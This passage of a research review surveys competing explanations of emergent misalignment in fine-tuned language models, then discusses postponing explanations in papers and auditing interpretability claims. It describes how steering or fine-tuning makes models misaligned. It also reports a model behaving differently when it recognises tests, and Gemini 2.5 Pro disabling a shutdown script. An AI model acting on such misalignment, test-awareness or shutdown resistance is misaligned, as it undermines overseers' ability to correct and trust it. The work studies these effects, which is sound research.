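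*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the steering test on four open models. It selected 126 features with suspicious descriptions, such as manipulation or mockery, and steering with 25 of them made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to make an assistant play an evil character. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

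As a control, they also steered with features drawn at random from those that had risen most during fine-tuning. In the three models with reported averages, the best rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, while the selected features averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. So steering with just any feature that fine-tuning has strengthened doesn't produce the effect.

However, fine-tuning evidently changes more than one persona. How much a feature's activation rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment steering with it produced, and the features that were best at producing misalignment were not reliably good at suppressing it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can re-align a misaligned model. Yet weakening many of these features in the original model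 did little to misalign it.

### One shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed a simpler picture in 2025, in which models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one direction in their activations. They found the direction by subtracting averages:

v = average h over misaligned answers − average h over aligned answers

Directions from different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Adding the direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. But all of those tests used a single model and its fine-tuned versions, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

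Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts that write to such a direction. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Out of 368 attention heads, they ranked the five that contributed most in each version, and three heads appeared in all three lists. They then replaced the outputs of each version's five heads with those of the original model:

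| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads matter, although it comes from only nine questions. It doesn't show that the mechanism is general, because all three datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. Models trained on such similar data might end up with similar parts even if other kinds of data produce quite different ones.

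Li and colleagues tested that possibility by including datasets in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, close to the earlier result. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, even the directions from medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

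They also removed directions from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.28%. If both datasets had produced misalignment through the same direction, the second removal should have lowered the rate too. It may have removed something that was limiting misalignment in the medical model. They don't compare this with removing a random direction, so it is hard to say how unusual the increase was. The result counts against a universal direction, but the evidence still supports a shared direction among models trained on data in similar formats.

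### Broad misalignment as the easier solution

A persona or a direction describes what fine-tuning changes, but doesn't explain why training makes a broad change when a narrow one would fit the data. Soligo and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), they argue that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on how the model handles ordinary pre-training text.

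Training should then rarely end in a narrow solution by accident. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They wanted a run that fitted the training data better than another run and was clearly better aligned. The apparent differences shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found no convincing case. This agrees with the prediction, but they tried only a few kinds of schedule on one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same place.

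Drake and Eberstadt found a narrow solution by changing the fine-tuning method. Most of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. When Qwen2.5-32B was trained on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA, but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. The two methods also used different learning rates, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a broad solution can't be the easier one under every method.

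In their revised account, broad misalignment depends on how close the training data is to a malicious persona and how much the fine-tuning method can change the model. LoRA can make only limited changes, so when the task is unfamiliar, adopting the persona is an easy way to fit the data. Full fine-tuning can change the model enough for it to learn to write insecure code directly, without the persona. Openly harmful advice is closer to the persona, and full fine-tuning on it also produced broad misalignment, in roughly 20% of answers. As a further test, they measured how much the persona would lower the loss on each of four datasets. Ranking the datasets by this measure gave the same order as ranking them by broad misalignment, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

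Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code, and found that misalignment appeared late. On average, a model had learned 93% of the task by the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. They conclude that the effect comes from overtraining, and that stopping early usually avoids it. The models apparently learned the narrow task first, which counts against the idea that the broad solution is easier but doesn't refute it. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, the more efficient circuit also takes over late, because it develops more slowly. Testing whether the same thing happens here would require measuring how efficient the narrow and broad solutions are as training proceeds.

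### A persona subspace from before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona, researchers should be able to find that persona in a model not fine-tuned on harmful data. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. He did this for four subject areas and kept four directions from each. The resulting subspaces (sets of directions) overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

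He then tested the subspace by intervention in both directions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The results are striking, and he fixed the subspace before running either test. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that never learns to give bad advice in one area is unlikely to give it in others. As in a restoration test, the intervention may just have damaged the training. The two scores also come from the same alignment rating, so anything that makes all the answers more benign lowers both. Nadaf says he can't distinguish removing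 a misalignment structure from removing the ability to represent a bad character.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning took away only 36% of the misalignment. Similarly, when Drake and Eberstadt removed a misaligned model's own persona direction, its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%. Either the remaining misalignment reaches the output by other routes, or removal after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention.

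In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered activations away from the persona while fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, and the finished models became more misaligned. The rate rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one, while steering in random directions caused no increase. This may not contradict Nadaf's result, because Nadaf removed the persona component, whereas Drake and Eberstadt pushed it in the opposite direction. To compensate, training may have adjusted the weights to push back towards the persona, which would show once the steering stopped.

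Nadaf uses his results to choose between two broader accounts. On the inference account, the model treats bad answers as evidence about what kind of author is writing and updates its general picture of that author. On the accumulation account, misalignment spreads because weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. He favours inference, partly because the first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on code labelled as educational.

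That difference was only about 7% of what the two datasets had in common, and ordinary friendly chat moved the model at least as strongly. The difference didn't carry through to behaviour either. After fine-tuning, Nadaf's insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational ones 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of what Betley's team found. The inference account may be right, but this model doesn't reproduce the contrast that most clearly suggested it.

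### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that researchers don't need a persona to predict the effect. In their view it is ordinary generalisation: a fine-tuned model behaves worst on questions that resemble its training data. They measured resemblance in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. For each question, they compared its activation with the average activation over the training prompts:

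distance = 1 − cosine similarity

They then fine-tuned the models, asked them 822 questions drawn from real chatbot conversations, and had another model score how harmful each answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. A value of −1 would mean that answers always became less harmful as distance grew. Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07, so the pattern came from fine-tuning.

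The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it is between averages for groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out most of the variation between questions, and because it comes from the layer where it was strongest in each case. Zhang and colleagues also predicted harm from activations recorded before fine-tuning, but for individual questions, and explained 20–50% of the variation. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful.

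A correlation like this would not by itself show causation, but Li and colleagues also intervened on the data. They rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. For example, a false statement about blood donation became a function that returned the wrong answer. The advice format, which is closer to that of the test questions, caused more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format cut the effect by 52.5% on average. Personas alone don't explain why the same harmful content causes much less misalignment when it is written as code.

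Work on where persona features come from supports the same conclusion. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features they had used for steering, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers had turned them into questions and answers. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to 10.8% of answers. Pairs written from random documents had a smaller effect, so content matters as well as form.

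It was unclear whether broad misalignment depended on the format of the training data or on something about machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. This produced broad misalignment, more so with the most down-voted answers, so machine-written text is not necessary. Like the synthetic data, those answers were written in reply to questions.

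Training on insecure code may also change a model's weights in a similar way to training on harmful answers. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradient from each training example with the gradients from harmful answers that the fine-tuned model later gave. In a Mistral model, a random insecure code example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, it did so 60.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

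The similarity account also clearly fails in one test by Li and colleagues, where adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the answers from mild to very harmful. Distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to harmfulness scores from other questions predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The direction is a useful predictor, but it was fitted to the outcome, and Li and colleagues leave the reason it works to future research.

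Their argument against personas is weaker than their argument against a universal direction. When they told four original models to act evil, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 in fine-tuned models. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so Olmo showed the same pattern when told to act evil as a fine-tuned model. Even where the patterns differ, a persona that fine-tuning has strengthened might be most active on questions like those in the training data, so the comparison is evidence only against the idea that fine-tuning switches on an evil persona on all questions.

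### Which accounts can be true together

| Account | What it explains | Intervention that supports it | Where it failed | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona features | Why bad data on one subject affects others | Steering single features produces and suppresses misalignment | A feature's rise in fine-tuning doesn't predict its effect under steering | All the others, if several personas are involved |
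| One shared direction | Why different fine-tuned models misbehave alike | Removing the direction reduces misalignment | Directions from advice and code barely match | The others, if it holds only for similar data |
| Easier solution | Why training makes a broad change | Changing the fine-tuning method changes whether the effect appears | Full fine-tuning on insecure code stayed narrow | All the others |
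| Earlier persona subspace | Why the effect forms so readily | Removing it during training prevents misalignment, and adding it produces misalignment | Removal also abolished the narrow task | Persona features and the easier solution |
| Similarity to training data | Which questions get harmful answers | Changing the format changes the size of the effect | Distance doesn't predict the effect of added tokens | All except a universal persona or direction |

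Most of these explanations fit into a single account, in which fine-tuning brings out a persona the model already has, because using it is an easy way to lower the loss, and the persona then becomes most active on questions that resemble the training data. Drake and Eberstadt come closest to this combined view. The main disagreement is about whether harmful answers would spread to similar questions without the persona.

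An explanation based only on weight changes would also be incomplete. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that harmful examples in a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any training. But this may be a different phenomenon. When Li and colleagues put eight harmful examples in the prompt, the correlation with distance was positive on average (+0.43), whereas with fine-tuning it was negative.

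### Handles, predictors and causes

Much of the dispute comes from treating three kinds of finding as the same. A handle is something researchers can change to control the behaviour. A predictor is something they can measure in advance to forecast it. A cause, here, is something that fine-tuning changed and that then produced the misalignment. One thing can be all three, but evidence for one role isn't evidence for another. For example, the fact that aspirin relieves headaches doesn't show that a lack of aspirin causes them.

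Steering mostly identifies features that can change a behaviour, whether or not they caused it. The 62% rate shows that a feature can make Gemma 3 misaligned, but not that it does so during fine-tuning. The rate is much higher than fine-tuning achieved, which suggests that steering pushes the feature further than training does. Vetter and colleagues nevertheless write that steering confirms that persona features mediate emergent misalignment. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model provides better evidence, because it tests something the model is using, but a feature could still counteract the behaviour without having caused it. The helpful-assistant features that OpenAI found are examples, at least where weakening them had little effect.

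Distance predicts the harmful behaviour, perhaps because similarity spreads it directly or because similar questions activate the same persona. The format experiment tests causation more directly, since changing the data changed the effect, but the new format altered more than distance. For instance, a model trained to put bad advice inside functions may have learned to misbehave only when writing code. To show that distance is responsible, researchers would need to test several formats at different distances and check that the effect changes with distance.

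Nadaf has come closest to testing whether a persona causes emergent misalignment, by removing the subspace during training. This would have been a strong test if the model had still learned the narrow task.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The studies also disagree because they measure different things. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that each account uses its own combination of code, data, models and training set-up, so none can be tested against the others. The definition of a misaligned answer also varies. Haseeb and Tahir count an answer only if it scores at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, while Vetter's team accept anything above 50. The rates of 62% and 45.4% therefore do not show that Vetter's feature is more powerful than Nadaf's subspace.

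Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to correct this. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets using the same procedure, and measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, and checked whether the models had simply become less capable.

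Scores on the usual eight questions showed fairly well how much a model had changed, but were a poor guide to the ways in which it had changed. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Repeated measurement of one model would give a difference of about 0.07. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet showed a clear increase in discrimination. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore cover several phenomena, as "in-context learning" did, and an explanation of one need not explain the rest.

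Susceptibility varies just as much between models. On the benchmark's overall scale, Ministral-3-14B changed by 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. Each combination in the benchmark had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from insecure code in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment. Domingues's team saw no clear relation with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two findings don't conflict.

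None of the five accounts yet explains why some models resist emergent misalignment, though all could be extended to do so. A resistant model might lack the persona, have one that is too far from the training data, or learn the narrow task too easily to need it. These possibilities imply different findings inside Qwen3.8-27B before fine-tuning. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have had less effect on that model because it has an unusual design and LoRA altered the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. Until researchers test these explanations, evidence from models that do become misaligned can't show that an account holds in general. Much of the evidence from interventions also comes from a single model family, Qwen2.5.

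Small features of the data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes how a handful of good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once. The paper traces most of this effect to a difference in answer length, and the rapid correction disappeared when the lengths were matched. Nadaf points out that the problem lay in the good answers generated for this study, so it doesn't undermine earlier ones. The result shows why interventions on training data need controls matched for format and length.

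### An experiment to separate the accounts

The most useful next experiment would let a model learn the narrow task while preventing its persona from changing. Removing the persona, as Nadaf did, takes away something the model may need. Researchers could instead hold it at its original value. If h is an activation in the model being fine-tuned, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and P picks out the persona subspace, they would replace h with

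h − Ph + Ph₀

Researchers would train models on bad medical advice in several formats, some more similar to the test questions than others, and keep the hold in place during testing. Any misalignment that remained would then have to have another cause.

If the persona is an essential step, the model should learn to give bad medical advice but stay well behaved on other subjects, whatever the format. If similarity alone is enough, the model should still give harmful answers to questions close to the training data, but not to distant ones. The easier-solution explanation also predicts that the model should need more training or larger weight changes to fit the same data without the persona. If the model can't learn the narrow task at all, the experiment has the same problem as Nadaf's, and giving bad medical advice may be part of what the persona does.

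The result would mean little without a control that removes random directions matching the persona subspace both in number and in how much of the model's activity they carry. Nadaf's random directions matched it only in number. The researchers would also need to measure learning of the narrow task without using the alignment score, for instance by how well the model predicts bad medical answers held back from training. They should search for the persona again after training, in case training has rebuilt it from other directions. They should run the experiment with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with several random seeds, and in at least one susceptible model from outside the Qwen family. None of the studies described here has done this.

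## Deciding whether to postpone an explanation, and how to say so

An experiment of that size would take dozens of training runs. Few research groups can run every such test before they publish, so they have to postpone some explanations. How well postponing works depends partly on whether anyone tests those explanations later.

### What becomes of future work

Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, traced 72,070 suggestions for future work from 23,113 papers on language processing, the oldest from 1979. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, picked the suggestions out of the papers' closing sections and sorted them into four kinds. The researchers then searched for later papers that cited the original or had an abstract resembling the suggestion, and the same model judged from the abstracts whether any of them took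 it up. By its count, later papers had addressed 50.0% of the suggestions:

| Kind of suggestion | Number | Addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a limitation of the work | 35,529 | 44.7% |
| Extend it to new data, tasks or languages | 21,800 | 53.8% |
| Take a new direction | 10,643 | 53.7% |
| Apply it to a practical use | 4,096 | 65.8% |

The median delay was two years, and 93.1% of the addressed suggestions had a follow-up that shared no author with the original paper.

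Boriceanu and colleagues defined "addressed" loosely. The model could answer yes, partial or no, and they counted a partial answer as addressed, even though the model's instructions defined "partial" as a paper on the same topic that does not do the specific work suggested. A postponed explanation could therefore count as addressed because somebody published another paper on the phenomenon, even if nobody tested the explanation.

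Two people checked the model's verdicts on 200 suggestions. Their agreement was only fair (kappa = 0.38), and the stricter checker accepted 73% of the verdicts that a suggestion had been addressed. Multiplying the uncorrected rate of 50% by 0.73 gives about 37%. This correction removes false matches but doesn't add follow-ups that the search missed. The search found no candidates for 16.3% of suggestions, and the researchers counted these as unaddressed. The more lenient checker also thought that later papers had addressed 46% of the near-misses that the model rejected. The true rate could therefore be above or below 37%, depending on what counts as a follow-up.

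Other figures suggest that the matching was often loose. One researcher with eight papers is credited with addressing 1,042 of other people's suggestions, or about 130 per paper, which is hard to believe if each match means the paper did something specific that was suggested. Loose matches would also inflate the 93.1%, because a paper that merely shares a topic with the original will usually be by someone else. The delays look odd too, since only 2.9% of follow-ups came between five and ten years after the original, but 18.3% came later. Boriceanu and colleagues suspect wrong publication dates in some of the most extreme cases.

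None of the four kinds covers only postponed explanations. A call to find out why a method works could be classified under repairs or new directions. The model was also instructed to discard statements like "Future work is needed" that don't name the work, so the vaguest postponements were mostly not counted. Nobody knows how often later researchers test a postponed explanation, but the 50% figure is probably too high.

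A stricter count produced a far lower figure, 6%. In *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) read all 27 papers from a 2019 conference on usable security and privacy and found 129 suggestions for future work. They then checked 978 later publications that cited those papers. Seven of these publications carried out a suggestion and acknowledged it, covering eight of the 129 suggestions. The researchers more often found work that matched a suggestion without mentioning it, which the 6% excludes. One person did most of the reading.

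This study comes closer to postponed explanations, because 34 of the 129 statements were about what influences a phenomenon the authors had observed. Three of the eight completed suggestions were of this kind. But a follow-up doesn't necessarily answer the question. One of the 2019 papers found that people in India were much more likely than people in the United States to share their security and privacy behaviour with others. It called for research to separate the effect of culture from that of other differences, such as the participants' working conditions. The follow-up that Suray and colleagues counted was a study of older adults in India, and a study of one country can't show whether culture or working conditions explain a difference between two.

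In another eight statements, authors said they would do the work themselves. None of these is among the eight completed suggestions, though some authors may have carried out their plans without referring back to them.

### The case for postponing

A phenomenon backed by solid evidence is worth reporting before anyone can explain it. If Betley and colleagues had waited to report emergent misalignment until they understood it, other groups would have started testing explanations later. In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) complain that the leading machine learning conferences undervalue experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. They call such experiments the "bedrock of many fields of science". Requiring a finished explanation as well would make this work even harder to publish.

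Other people may also be better placed to find the explanation, and they have less to lose if the favoured account fails. Independent groups ran the experiments that gave evidence against the claims that internal covariate shift explains batch normalisation's success and that gradient noise is the main reason for Adam's.

A rushed explanation can do more harm than none. Ioffe and Szegedy put "reducing internal covariate shift" in the title of their batch normalization paper. If they had reported only the faster training, engineers would have found the method just as useful, and everyone could have seen that nobody yet knew why training was faster.

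### The case against

Readers may act on a paper's explanation even when it is only a guess. Take the imaginary method that improves an image classifier by dropping the training images with the highest loss. Suppose a hospital reads that the method works by removing wrong labels, and applies it to scans with many labelling errors. If the method actually works by removing difficult images, the hospital may be throwing out its examples of rare diseases. It would have made a bad decision because of an untested explanation, even though the published accuracy figures were all correct.

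Postponement also divides credit badly. The paper that reports the finding gets the attention, and its author saves the effort of testing the explanation. A later test may neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, and Nakkiran and Belkin say reviewers undervalue such work, so whoever runs the test may get little credit for it.

Some authors may not want anyone to take up their suggestions. Suray and colleagues speculate that authors keep suggestions vague so that rivals can't do the work first, announce plans to reserve a topic, or mention further work to placate critical reviewers. They have no direct evidence of these motives, but a suggestion written for any of these reasons would be of little help to the next researcher.

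Labelling a guess as a guess deals with much of the first problem, since the hospital would at least have been warned. It doesn't help with the second, because the label gives no one a reason to run the test.

### Phenomena that may not need their own explanation

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers spend too much effort separately explaining surprising results that rarely appear when people train models for practical use. Their examples include grokking, double descent and lottery tickets, which have all attracted a great deal of research.

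Statistics textbooks teach that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls and then rises, because a large model can memorise its training examples. In double descent, the error falls again as the model grows further. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that suitable precautions against overfitting, such as stopping training early, tend to remove the rise. Studies of how language models and image Transformers improve with size generally don't show the rise.

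The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that, if trained alone, could match the large network's accuracy after training. Experiments support this, and it seemed that training only the small network could take less compute. But the original method finds the small network by training the large one first, which eliminates the savings, and attempts to find it in advance have not led to a practical method. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis with Michael Carbin, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets as a research area, though he thought the paper still had lessons for how to do science.

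Jeffares and van der Schaar distinguish narrow explanations, which fit one phenomenon and predict nothing else, from broad theories of how networks learn. To show how easily a narrow explanation can fit, they invented one. They rounded a network's weights to whole numbers and counted the primes. Averaged over ten random seeds, the count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking. In the grokking network, the weights start too small to round to primes and happen to grow large enough as test accuracy rises. In double descent, bigger networks also have more weights to count. Someone who believed the theory might try to improve a network by giving it more prime weights.

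Jeffares and van der Schaar give fairly strong evidence that double descent and lottery tickets matter little in everyday practice. It is harder to say what researchers should have done instead. They list useful results from studying these phenomena. For example, double descent made researchers reconsider the supposed trade-off between models that are too simple and models that are too complex, and lottery tickets influenced methods for compressing networks. Some of these benefits came from people who were trying to explain the phenomena, and nobody knows what those people would have found by working on something else. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that usefulness is hard to predict, but reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random choice.

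They exempt phenomena that matter in practice, where even a narrow explanation may be valuable, so their argument doesn't justify leaving batch normalisation or Adam unexplained. For a phenomenon that is only a curiosity, they suggest that researchers ask whether their explanation predicts anything beyond the set-up in which they developed it. If it doesn't, researchers can postpone the test and probably leave the explanation out of the paper.

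### How much understanding is enough

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but in late 2025 it announced a new approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* treats partial understanding as often sufficient, and recommends choosing a practical problem, trying the simplest methods first and judging them by results.

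Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This gave them good reason to stop trusting the original result of no misbehaviour, even though they understood little of what was going on inside the model.

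Whether partial understanding is enough here depends on the claim. It is enough to support the claim that the model can misbehave in these tests when its activations are changed. The stronger claim, that the model would misbehave at this rate if it believed the situation was real, is justified only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of the test and changed nothing else. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

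A member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in 2025. The essay compares a fix that nobody understands to changing settings in broken software until it runs again. The fix may work today, but you can't tell what will break it. This is a good reason not to postpone an explanation forever when people will rely on the method in new conditions. It is a weaker reason to delay publication, because full understanding is a long way off. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of it.

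Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, to describe broad quantities such as the loss and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They point to simplified networks that researchers can already solve exactly, simple laws relating performance to size, and patterns that recur across very different models. For instance, image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

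One of the examples given by Simon and colleagues has already proved useful to engineers. The best learning rate for a network normally falls as the network gets wider, so engineers had to search for it again at each size. By studying infinitely wide networks, theorists worked out how to scale the training settings with width so that the best learning rate stays almost constant. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small model and use the same value for a large one. But real networks are far from infinitely wide, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully account for how well this works, so the explanation is still partly postponed.

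If they are right, a general theory may eventually replace many of the explanations that researchers now devise for single results. Work on single results is still useful in the meantime, because a general theory will need reliable measurements to account for, including records of which explanations have failed. For example, Simon and colleagues still list Adam's advantage over simpler algorithms as an open question, and anyone working on it can now start from the finding that the advantage remains when the noise is removed. They also respond to the objection that the effort is pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They expect the main advances to come from people working with AI, and argue that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow.

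### Three questions to ask before postponing

Authors can usually decide whether to postpone an explanation by asking three questions:

1. Does the conclusion depend on the explanation? To find out, delete the explanation and see whether the main claim still stands.
2. What would the cheapest distinguishing test cost, compared with the experiments already in the paper?
3. Who would act on the explanation, and what would happen if it were wrong?

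The answers point to different courses:

| | The test is cheap | The test is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion depends on the explanation | Run the test | Narrow the conclusion to what the results show |
| The conclusion stands without it, but readers would act on it | Run the test | Publish, and call the explanation untested wherever it appears, including the abstract |
| Little depends on it | Run the test if convenient | Publish, and label the explanation a guess or leave it out |

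Authors can easily overestimate how much work a test takes by thinking first of the most elaborate one. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through mathematics problems on a computer. When the model learned that the computer would shut down before the problems were finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. One explanation was that the model was trying to preserve itself. Another was that its instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it sometimes put the problems first.

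Here the conclusion depends heavily on why the model resisted shutdown, and many people would act on a report that it did so to save itself. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion, rather than searching its activations for a drive to survive. For the test, they only added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied. It might still have a weak preference for staying on that a firm instruction overrides, but the result is strong evidence against a drive that defies instructions.

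Batch normalisation belongs in the middle row of the table because it sped up training whatever the cause, but later researchers built on the explanation. The noise test that eventually counted against that explanation needed few resources compared with the original experiments, and the inventors could have run something similar before publishing.

A time limit helps when a team can't predict how long a test will take. Google DeepMind aims to learn within about two weeks whether a line of exploration is promising, and recommends extending the limit no more than once. A team that reaches the limit without a testable prediction can still publish the phenomenon and say that the cause is unknown.

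### Wording the postponement

Suppose a team trains some language models on web pages and others on the same data with a tenth of the pages replaced by program code. Averaged over three runs of each kind, the models trained without code solve 41% of logic puzzles and those trained with it solve 48%. The team suspects that models learn from code to work in ordered steps. But the replaced web pages might have been so poor that any clean text would have improved the results.

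The finding stands without either explanation, but other companies would act on the answer. If code is responsible, they should collect more of it, and if clean text is enough, they could tidy up their web pages instead. The team first looks for a cheap test by repeating the comparison in much smaller models, but the gain doesn't appear there. A test at full size would take nine weeks, so the team decides to postpone. It could write:

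> Understanding why code improves reasoning is an interesting direction for future work.

This sentence gives the next researcher nothing to do. It also assumes part of what needs testing, because "code improves reasoning" already credits the code and not the removal of bad pages. A better version would be:

> We don't know why the score rose. Code may teach the model to work in ordered steps, or any clean text may be better than the pages we removed. A later study could replace the same pages with edited reference books. If code is the cause, the score should stay near 41%. If clean text is enough, it should reach about 48%, and a score in between would suggest that both matter. We could not afford to run this test at full size, and we could not use smaller models because the gain did not appear in them. We have released the list of pages we removed.

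Papers often describe future work too vaguely. One of the security papers says that "more research is needed to design optimal systems to induce best behavior", which could apply to almost any project in its field. Suray and colleagues advise authors to state a clear objective and a possible method, and to put suggestions under their own heading in the discussion so that readers can find them.

It is unclear whether researchers follow up specific suggestions more often than vague ones. Of the 31 statements that Suray and colleagues classed as broad or ambiguous, later researchers carried out two (6.5%), compared with six of the other 98 (6.1%). None of the eight had proposed a method. With so few cases, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Boriceanu and colleagues suggest that wording explains why applications are followed up more often than repairs, but repairs may also be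 harder, and their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if nobody runs the test with the reference books, the longer paragraph would help a company decide whether to pay for more code, because the company would learn that cleaner web pages might work just as well.

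## Reviewing and auditing explanations

Reviewers see an explanation while its authors can still reword it or run another experiment. They have little time, so they need to know which checks to make first and how much each one can establish.

### Reproducing a number and confirming a mechanism

A check may establish that a paper's numbers reproduce, that its wording matches its evidence, or that its mechanism is right. A paper can pass one of these checks and fail another, as *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows with an imaginary study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study uses activation patching and concludes that certain components do the reasoning behind the "urgent" label. Auditors repeat the work with new random seeds and similar prompts, and the main plots look much the same.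 Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they compare the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the components have almost no effect or push the wrong way, so the reproduced numbers don't support the study's conclusion.

Suppose the researchers correct this and find one attention head that still matters by the better measure. They write only that it "mediates the model's response to chest pain". Their clean descriptions say "crushing chest pain", and their corrupted ones say "mild ankle pain" instead. Restoring the head's clean activation brings back the urgent label in 90 of 100 cases, and another team gets 91. The word "mediates" is also fair, because the researchers intervened on the head.

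The mechanism could still be wrong, because the two descriptions differ in severity as well as in the part of the body, and a head that carried only severity would give the same result. To test this, the researchers could patch the head's activation from "crushing ankle pain" into a run on "mild ankle pain". If the model moves towards "urgent", the head carries severity. A hospital that believed the original account might trust the model to catch a patient with mild chest pain, and the model could miss that patient.

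### A short check for reviewers

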